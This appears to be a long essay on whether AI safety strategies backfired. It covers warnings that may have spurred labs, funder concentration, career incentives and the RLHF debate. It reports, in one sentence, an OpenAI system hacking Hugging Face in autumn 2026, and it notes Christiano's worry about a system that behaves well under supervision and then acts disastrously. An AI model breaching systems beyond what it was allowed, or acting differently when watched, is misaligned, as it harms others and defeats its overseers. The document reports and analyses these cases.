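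Ana and Ben might also disagree about whether a sign is twice as likely when a strategy backfires. If Ben thinks it is just as likely when the strategy works, no number of such signs will change Ben's estimate. A good trial leaves much less room for this disagreement. The deaths in CAST's early results were about 2,900 times as likely if the drugs raised mortality by the observed amount as if they had no effect. Even a ratio a tenth as large would have raised Ben's estimate from 5 percent to about 94 percent.

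### Did public warnings speed up the race?

Members of the community have publicly warned about powerful AI for more than a decade. Critics say the warnings drew in the founders of the companies now racing each other, concentrated the industry, and provoked hostility to safety. Defenders say the warnings were right and that people are finally acting on them.

The charge about founders has the most documentation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the first people to take seriously the idea of AI far more intelligent than humans. According to Alton, in *The end is nigh*, he also helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes his influence on the investor Peter Thiel and on one of DeepMind's founders. But Yudkowsky had begun as an enthusiast who wanted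 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, so some of that influence may have come from his enthusiasm rather than his warnings.

Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI (Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Yudkowsky was a fierce critic of OpenAI, so Altman may have meant the tweet partly as a taunt.

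Emails from OpenAI's early years suggest a different motive. Altman wrote in 2015 that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Elon Musk, another founder, worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. A critic can reply that people fear a rival's AGI only if they believe AGI is possible, and that the warnings spread this belief. A defender can answer that Google already owned DeepMind and would have kept developing AI anyway, and that without OpenAI the other leading companies might have had less interest in safety.

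In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the warnings against another accusation, that AI companies use them to advertise their products or shut out competitors. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before working in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

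This is good evidence that Amodei was sincere, but it does not show that the warnings didn't backfire. If they drew future founders into the field, we would expect those founders to have been sincerely worried early on. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a post by the blogger henryaj, recounts how Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its models despite colleagues' doubts, then left to found Anthropic, which also built frontier models. The post compares this to the story of Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb and at first kept the idea from other scientists.

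In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that regulators and industry leaders, out of fear of superintelligence, are trying to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He says the public would then understand the technology less and have fewer tools to defend itself against misuse. Much of this is a forecast about rules that do not exist yet, and there is evidence against it so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that models anyone can download were closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control.

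Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* gave a gloomy account of hostility to AI safety in early 2025. Advocates had considerable success in 2023, when their meetings with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, led to the UK's AI Safety Institute and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Governments then dropped "safety" from the summits' title, and US Vice President JD Vance disavowed it in Paris. Leicht blamed a political swing against Democrats and technology regulation, but also the community's choice to court elites and neglect the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

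A critic can say that the warnings provoked all this, while a defender can say that any serious attempt to limit AI would have made enemies because so much money is at stake. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on optimism about AI.

Defenders' strongest evidence is that the warnings came true, but this shows only that the danger was real. The arms race that Amodei feared in 2017 is under way, and the largest companies have weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If the people who gave the warnings helped to start the race, they helped to make their own prediction come true, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money.

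Defenders can also point to the autumn of 2026, when concern surged after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter cites a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington that autumn to meet one representative, about six came in with questions. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, most of the senators already understood terms such as "misalignment".

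A defender can say that years of warnings taught lawmakers what the hack meant, but a critic can reply that the hack would have alarmed them anyway and that OpenAI might never have existed without the warnings. Concern about AI had also not become a priority for voters, who ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

Judgments of the warnings also depend on when people make them. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the warnings seemed to have helped create another competitor. During the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they looked like a triumph. By early 2025, Leicht was telling advocates that their approach was obsolete, and by autumn 2026 a senator was asking whether Congress should outlaw AI that improves itself. The warnings changed much less over this period than the judgments of them. Those judgments also follow political attention, which can rise even as the risk rises.

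### What people could still find out

People could write down in advance what they expect a strategy to do. Leicht argued in 2025 that an accident might revive support for safety policy but that advocates could not count on one. The article gives no probability or date, so the surge of 2026 neither confirms nor refutes his argument. Suppose Ana and Ben each record two probabilities before a campaign begins: the chance that a major government will loosen its AI rules within two years if the campaign is harmful, and the chance that it will do so if the campaign is not. These probabilities fix how much the event should change each person's mind, so neither can reinterpret it afterwards.

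An outsider should hold these records. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of testing, but no independent party dated the notes, so they treat all their results as exploratory. Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations are more formal versions of the same idea.

Comparing companies can show whether founders who took the warnings seriously run their companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Axios reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. All three owe something to early concern about AI, but xAI got a failing grade even though its founder, Musk, had shared that concern. The institute issues warnings of its own, so it is not a neutral judge, and with so few companies, the pattern could be chance. Above all,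 the grades measure how these companies behave, so they can't show how fast the race would have gone without them.

Researchers might learn more about policy by comparing countries. They could compare spending on safety testing and AI subsidies by governments whose leaders met safety advocates early, as Sunak did, with spending by similar governments whose leaders did not. But leaders choose whom they meet, and governments copy one another, so the effect of those meetings would be hard to isolate.

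Insider records can help explain why people made a decision. Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission made many internal documents public, though he lost in May 2026 when jurors found that the claim came too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). In June 2015, Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI published, Altman promised bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman was trying to win Musk over, so these emails may be better evidence of what Musk wanted to hear than of what Altman believed.

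Records of arguments between colleagues are more useful. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If he remembers correctly, OpenAI's leaders heard the warnings, but not all of them were persuaded to put cooperation ahead of winning.

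Researchers can also test one link in the causal chain at a time. For the warnings to have backfired through the founders, four things must be true: the warnings led people to start companies, those companies would not otherwise have existed, they sped up AI, and the extra speed raised the risk by more than the warnings lowered it in other ways.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic gives each of four steps a 70 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are, so that all four have about a 24 percent chance of being true together. Strong evidence that raises one step to 95 percent would lift the total only to about 33 percent, while strong evidence that cuts one step to 10 percent would lower it to about 3 percent. Testing individual steps is therefore a better way to refute a particular claim that a strategy backfired than to confirm it.

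Some links can be tested by experiment. Researchers could show a warning about AI to a randomly chosen group, then ask that group and one that had not seen it whether they want tighter limits or a faster national programme. Surveys by the pollster David Shor, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, come fairly close to this. Large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after being reminded of the risk from China. "Action" can mean many things, but the result is some evidence against the idea that talk of powerful AI makes the public want a race. An experiment on voters would not show how officials, such as the next Treasury secretary, would respond.

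## How do funders, careers and identity affect a change of course?

If someone found good evidence that a safety strategy had backfired, the people who had to act on it would include many who chose the strategy, earn their living from it or met most of their friends through it. Psychologists began to study the first of these obstacles, having chosen the strategy, in the 1970s. They gave people responsibility for a choice and then told them it had gone badly.

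### Why people put more into a failing choice

Barry Staw published the best-known experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of an invented company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. Some students first chose which division should receive $10 million for research. They then read the next five years' results, in which their chosen division had either improved or declined, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after learning that a predecessor had made the first.

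| Average share of the $20 million that went to the division chosen earlier | It had declined | It had improved |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor had chosen it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students who had picked a declining division gave it about $3.6 million more than students who had inherited one. A struggling division may need research money more than a healthy one does, so the exercise had no correct answer. That need can't explain the gap, though, because it applies equally to an inherited division.

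*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, pooled several decades of later studies. Decision-makers still tended to escalate their commitment more when they were responsible for the original decision, had already spent more resources, or faced threats to their self-image. The paper also examined social pressures and organisational structure.

Staw's students had little at stake except pride, while a grantmaker or researcher may also lose income and reputation. The students also saw figures that plainly showed a decline, whereas supporters of a safety strategy can usually question whether it has failed, which makes it easier to continue without feeling stubborn.

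Newcomers should find it easier to abandon a strategy that backfires, and Coefficient Giving took on an almost totally new leadership team in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global health and was at first a bit sceptical of the focus on AI, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He now thinks the early AI bets "look quite prescient". He has some evidence, since Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start, was one of two main groups that OpenAI called in to analyse the Hugging Face hack. But Berger has run the organisation since 2023, so he is no longer a newcomer judging somebody else's choices.

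### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy is falling, from about 72 percent in 2025 to an expected 54 percent in 2026, because other funders are growing faster. The table uses Manifund's best guesses, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
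| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
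| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. On these figures, that number was about 1.8 in 2025 and is about 3.0 in 2026.

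Even that overstates the funders' independence. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators. A strategy that Moskovitz believed in could therefore receive his money through three of the funders in the table.

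Several of these donors have also invested in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also took part. Schmidt's foundation is one of the five smaller funders. The announcement doesn't show what any of them own today, but people who pay for AI safety work have invested in a company that this work may need to criticise.

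Much more money from AI companies may be coming. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated in March 2026 that the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation of $380 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same handful of companies whether founders, employees or the companies give it.

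A donor who owns Anthropic shares has a financial motive to doubt that supporting Anthropic has backfired. Even an honest donor in this position would be harder to convince, because they would have more reason to want the evidence of harm to be wrong. The same donor might also back strategies unrelated to the company, and could abandon those as easily as anyone else.

Some organisations have tried to remove the conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, invest in AI companies, by default they donate the equity to a malaria charity. This is meant to leave them with no financial interest in companies affected by the policies they fund. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, takes none from AI companies or their executives.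 Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from them. When Transformer asked, it found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

### What grantees say about their funders

A dominant funder can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, has sat in meetings where organisations planning their strategy asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could replace a grantee's largest supporter. Many grantees have no such replacement. Lewars runs a fund and would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, a conflict of interest he declares.

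Coefficient Giving accepted part of this criticism in October 2025. It wrote that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the money and that other funders could correct the two organizations' blind spots. It also reported that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any single source.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants there, had defended the organisation in late 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also wrote that several grantees regularly criticised AI companies in official communications, though he thought such criticism was too rare.

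When some readers doubted this, Muehlhauser posted about 30 links that a colleague had collected, mostly to social media posts by staff and grantees. Six were by Adam Gleave of FAR AI. Several grantees had also signed an open letter calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public about risks.

A commenter then questioned some of the names. Two of the critics were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. A third worked at the Alignment Research Center. The commenter believed the center had avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, but Open Philanthropy had funded it before, so that example was still valid.

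Most of the list remains after removing two names, and the list is still good evidence that grantees can criticise AI companies in public. Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample, so it can't show how many others kept quiet. It also provides little evidence of whether grantees will criticise the funder. That matters more here, because if a strategy that Coefficient Giving has backed for years turned out to be harmful, its grantees would have to tell Coefficient Giving that it had been wrong.

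The commenter accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money. Muehlhauser's first post had said that his team recommended right-of-centre policy projects to several funders, without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. He later confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and added that the shortage was of good projects, not money. Still, anyone planning such a project would have wanted to know the largest donor's position, and it emerged only because commenters asked.

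Moskovitz came close to conceding the point in a public discussion in 2024. After Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, described the mood among Open Philanthropy's staff, Moskovitz trusted Habryka's reading over his own and accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended.

Habryka's case suggests that the effect has limits. He was among the funder's most persistent public critics, and two years later Moskovitz was putting money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched. But Habryka had a large following and another major donor, Jaan Tallinn. A junior researcher with one grant and no reputation would take a bigger risk by criticizing a funder.

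Junior researchers also have a recent reason to be careful. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found public statements by the recipient "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This shows that a researcher can lose a grant over public statements, though not that the fund would punish someone for criticising its strategy. Cautious people may still draw a broader lesson than the fund intended.

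### How quickly one funder can stop

The same concentration of money makes it possible to leave a field quickly. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. It also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. It had told the grantees immediately affected before the announcement. Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the grants, apologised to these grantees for the surprise and described such heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

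Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost the funder behind much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. That funder's decision ended some of the work. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding.

Good Ventures said it left because it wanted to concentrate on fewer areas that its leaders had the time and conviction to support. It was not acting on evidence of harm, and it said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Moskovitz explained that even a small grant took up his attention and could expose him to criticism. He was not yet convinced that insects should take priority over chickens, cows or pigs, and preferred to leave insect work to someone who felt strongly about it.

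Good Ventures withdrew because it lacked time and conviction, not because of evidence that the work was backfiring. This shows that a dominant funder can act fast without having to persuade anyone else, but not whether it would act on evidence of harm. A withdrawal for these reasons also gives others no reason to stop. Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. By October 2025 it was again open to funding work on digital minds and was considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects.

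Lewars would rather have two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. Having more funders increases the risk that the most optimistic one will back a harmful project, but a simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose a strategy is harmful and each funder has a one-in-five chance of misjudging it as good.

| Money left in the harmful strategy | One large funder | Two funders of half the size, judging independently |
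|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% |
| Half | Impossible | 32% |
| All | 20% | 4% |

A second funder makes it less likely that the strategy will end completely, but also much less likely that it will continue at full funding. On average, a fifth of the money stays in the strategy either way, so the better arrangement depends on how the harm grows with spending. One funder is safer if a small amount of money is enough to cause most of the damage, as with publishing a dangerous method, while two are safer if the damage comes mainly from scale. However, two funders who hire the same people and read the same essays would often make the same mistake.

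Any one funder is also becoming less able to end a strategy. Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026, more than twice what Coefficient gave in 2025. If Coefficient dropped a strategy now, the others could afford to keep it going.

### Friends, employers and shared beliefs

Researchers who change employers remain close to the same people. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier AI company. These ties help people share information quickly, but they also mean that someone who calls a strategy harmful may be accusing a partner or a former manager of making the world more dangerous.

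Careers can make a strategy grow without any new evidence in its favour. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described this happening in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and some academics who studied language models took up the label. Each had a sensible reason to join. If the approach later proved harmful, the students would have to retrain, their advisers would lose a popular subject and the funders would have to explain years of grants.

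Researchers at companies may avoid a subject before anyone forbids it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to begin. People questioned spending time on work they expected to be refused permission to publish. He asked to remain anonymous because he feared for his career. His account concerns only one company, but it describes how researchers' caution could prevent evidence of harm from being produced.

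McLean interviewed 17 people for FAR AI in 2023 and 2024 about the AI safety movement's mistakes, and they recognised some of these problems. Three thought the movement was too cosy with the AI companies, where many safety researchers worked and had an interest in their employer's success. Some former employees had signed contracts limiting what they could say about a company, in some cases for life. Four interviewees thought many people in the movement did not think enough for themselves. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the movement was insular on purpose, because its members wanted to work with people who shared their views.

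Their most common complaint, made by nine of them, was that the movement relied too much on certain theoretical arguments. Three said it had underestimated the chances of winning over the public and passing laws. Jamie Bernardi traced this to rationalists' distrust of governments, low opinion of people's ability to coordinate, and dislike of consensus views. Rationalists are a community interested in improving human reasoning, and many early AI safety researchers came from it. If Bernardi is right, many members dismissed policy work partly because of the kind of people they were.

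But the movement did change its mind about policy, and by the time of the interviews many of its members worked on AI governance. So a shared outlook can delay a change of course without preventing it. One commenter on the interviews defended the earlier focus on technical research, arguing that people with so little political skill would probably have failed at policy or made things worse.

The interviews show that members will discuss the movement's mistakes openly and by name, which is easier than giving up their own work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, thought that several theoretical research programmes were unlikely to help with safety, but this is much easier to say about other people's programmes than about the one that pays the speaker's salary.

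### Ngo's argument about rationalisation

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) makes the harsher charge that incentives distort people's reasoning as well as their willingness to speak. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI. His argument concerns marginal impact, the difference one more person or project makes given what everyone else will do.

To estimate their impact, people must imagine what would have happened without them. Many versions are plausible, so someone who wants a prestigious job can focus on the ones in which taking it helps. They might reason that a company will build a powerful model anyway, so it is better to have a careful person on the team. Many careful people can reason this way at once, each assuming that the others' work would have happened anyway.

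Ngo's main example of such reasoning is the "overhang" argument. If companies hold back from using the hardware and ideas they already have, these would pile up, and a company that later used them all at once could make a sudden and dangerous leap. On this view, faster progress now makes later progress slower and safer. Ngo accepts that this could happen in principle. But he says people applied the argument to whichever cause of progress they wanted to speed up, including investment and better algorithms, and assumed that something else would hold AI back later. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up every cause, nothing will be left to slow AI down later.

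Rationalisation would matter less if colleagues pointed it out. Ngo argues that they rarely did, because they feared criticising powerful people publicly and the community expected them to assume good faith. Many may have privately doubted a leader's motives without knowing that others did too.

Ngo includes himself. While working in the field, he downvoted a post that criticised the community's relationship with AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also believed Sam Altman when Altman argued, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power.

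These admissions are good evidence about Ngo, who had no obvious reason to invent them. His claims about other people's motives, including those behind RLHF, are weaker because he infers them from what people did and what resulted. An argument can suit somebody's career and still be correct. The theory could also become impossible to refute if critics treat every defence of a strategy as another rationalisation. Critics would be more convincing if they could show that someone used an argument when it favoured their work and rejected it when it did not. Ngo's account of Altman comes closest to this.

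Ngo argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, so someone could accept his account of how the community reasons and still doubt that any particular strategy backfired.

### Nobody gets credit for harm avoided

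The first reply to Ngo, from a researcher called Jan, described what happened to people who behaved as Ngo wanted. In early 2023 Jan's research group, ACS, discussed why language models were poor at long tasks. The models lacked space to work through a problem, as people do on paper, and good software around them would help. The group thought these ideas would clearly advance capabilities, so it did not write about them and carried on with theoretical work.

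ACS then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Jan thinks that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. The group got "~zero credit for steps not taken", because outsiders could not see the work it had left undone.

Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about its conduct. Jan's second point was that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed, and nobody would now cite them as an example of integrity.

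A doctor who stopped prescribing encainide after the CAST trial could use the trial's comparison group to estimate how many deaths the change would prevent. Somebody who abandons a safety strategy can only imagine what would have happened if it had continued. The damage from abandoning it is much easier to see, because colleagues lose their jobs and years of work come to nothing. So even people who believe a strategy is harmful may expect to be blamed for ending it and never thanked.

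Another commenter felt that Jan's reply had lost sight of what was at stake. He wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities but would much rather not die, and that trouble with funding mattered little compared with hastening human extinction. Jan answered that a few people can hold to this, but that most people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, so they do not knowingly choose money over survival. Jan added that intelligence gives little protection because clever people invent better justifications, and concluded that changing the incentives would be better than relying on self-sacrifice.

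Ngo replied that his main interest was in leaders, since a few who behaved very well would make it easier for others to improve. Both views could be right. A respected person who gives up a harmful strategy may make it safer for others to follow, but their assistants still need jobs afterwards. A funder could help by promising to support people for a year or two after a programme closes, so that they could report honestly and still pay their rent.

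### When a company dismisses a critic

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether somebody was fired for dissenting. For example, an AI company might fire a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator. The company might say that the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says that talking to evaluators was part of the job and that the company wanted to get rid of a critic.

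Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information even when an employee shares it to make AI safer. It can also enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people whose concerns it finds inconvenient. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what the researcher sent to the evaluator, what the company had allowed the researcher to share, and how it had treated employees who broke the same rules for other reasons.

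The researcher's former colleagues would have to decide what to do without knowing all of this. An employee who thinks a company's safety strategy is doing harm will probably need to show the evidence to someone outside the company, and much of it will be confidential. Even if the company's account of the dismissal were entirely accurate, that employee would have a reason to check with a lawyer before talking to an evaluator, or to say nothing.

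## Did research on human feedback backfire, and how did its authors respond?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and later helped companies turn language models into products. Critics say it brought dangerous AI closer. One of its developers has answered them in detail, so we can compare what he expected with what happened, and with what he and his colleagues did next.

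### From toy tasks to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) traces the work to views he has held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it on people's judgments of how much they would like the results of its actions. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because people often can't predict an action's results and because a system could behave well under supervision and then do something disastrous too quickly for anyone to correct it.

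Christiano hoped to fix this with more elaborate methods, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them judge work they couldn't judge alone. But these methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to interest others in its deeper problems.

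At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The first project taught simple behaviours to agents in toy environments and worked surprisingly well. An attempt with language models that year did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, built a larger team that finished a language-model version in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and a group under Ryan Lowe continued the work, which led to InstructGPT, a set of models OpenAI announced in early 2022.

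Ngo's history of the period in *What just happened?* covers a second line of work. In 2021 OpenAI's John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment research, arguing roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was a poor argument. Someone who was around the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training.

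OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Google and Microsoft began to race each other, and many billions of dollars flowed into AI.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the launch. He still stood behind his reasons for the work.

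He first argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time and that they would have developed it anyway once it mattered more. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

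He also argued that RLHF was a necessary first step. Few people will work on the subtle failures of a method that nobody has built, especially while models fail in more obvious ways. Building it shows which of the feared problems are real. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

Critics said that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have hidden the same problems with other quick fixes. He thought it was too optimistic to expect superficial failures to force anyone to look for deep solutions.

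The first two arguments are in tension. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits would have arrived too, and one commenter concluded that in that case the work made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a better way, still matters. He is right, but then both the harm and the benefit come mainly from the head start. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they sped up one ingredient of commercial AI by a year and gained a year to work on whatever came next.

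Much therefore depends on how well researchers used the head start. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He had expected them to start working on models about 100 times smaller. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came.

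Christiano also conceded that improving RLHF did not automatically count as alignment research or do more good than harm. He accepted that if the whole approach proved unworkable, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would not be real. He thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models than against RLHF itself.

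### How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone replied under Christiano's post that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled that defenders of RLHF, including Christiano, had doubted this, but said he might be misremembering the details.

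Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good conversations, would have had a very similar effect.

The closest comparison is between two of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a supervised method and text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the newer model was a real but modest improvement. But the supervised model had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it also depended on human feedback. The newer model may also have had better training data. The comparison therefore can't show how well OpenAI would have done if nobody had worked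 on learning from human ratings.

Habryka found stronger evidence in Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without RLHF. It behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

Ngo also relies on Sydney, along with a result from OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already received supervised training, which would make the result a direct challenge to Christiano. In the sentence reporting the result, however, OpenAI calls it only a GPT-3 model. InstructGPT's training also included a supervised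 stage, so if the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows the combined effect of supervised training and RLHF, not how much RLHF added.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also objected that the small model had probably overfitted to the raters OpenAI had trained it to please. If so, it had learned their particular tastes and would impress other people less. Ngo at first said that this hardly affected his point, but when a reader pressed him, he accepted that allowing for it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still made the narrower complaint that Christiano had helped to publish such a striking result and then left it out of his defence.

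Habryka also guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano called this totally unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion for 2023. By that measure, an extra $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. They then estimated how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive.

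| Who estimated | What they were estimating | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

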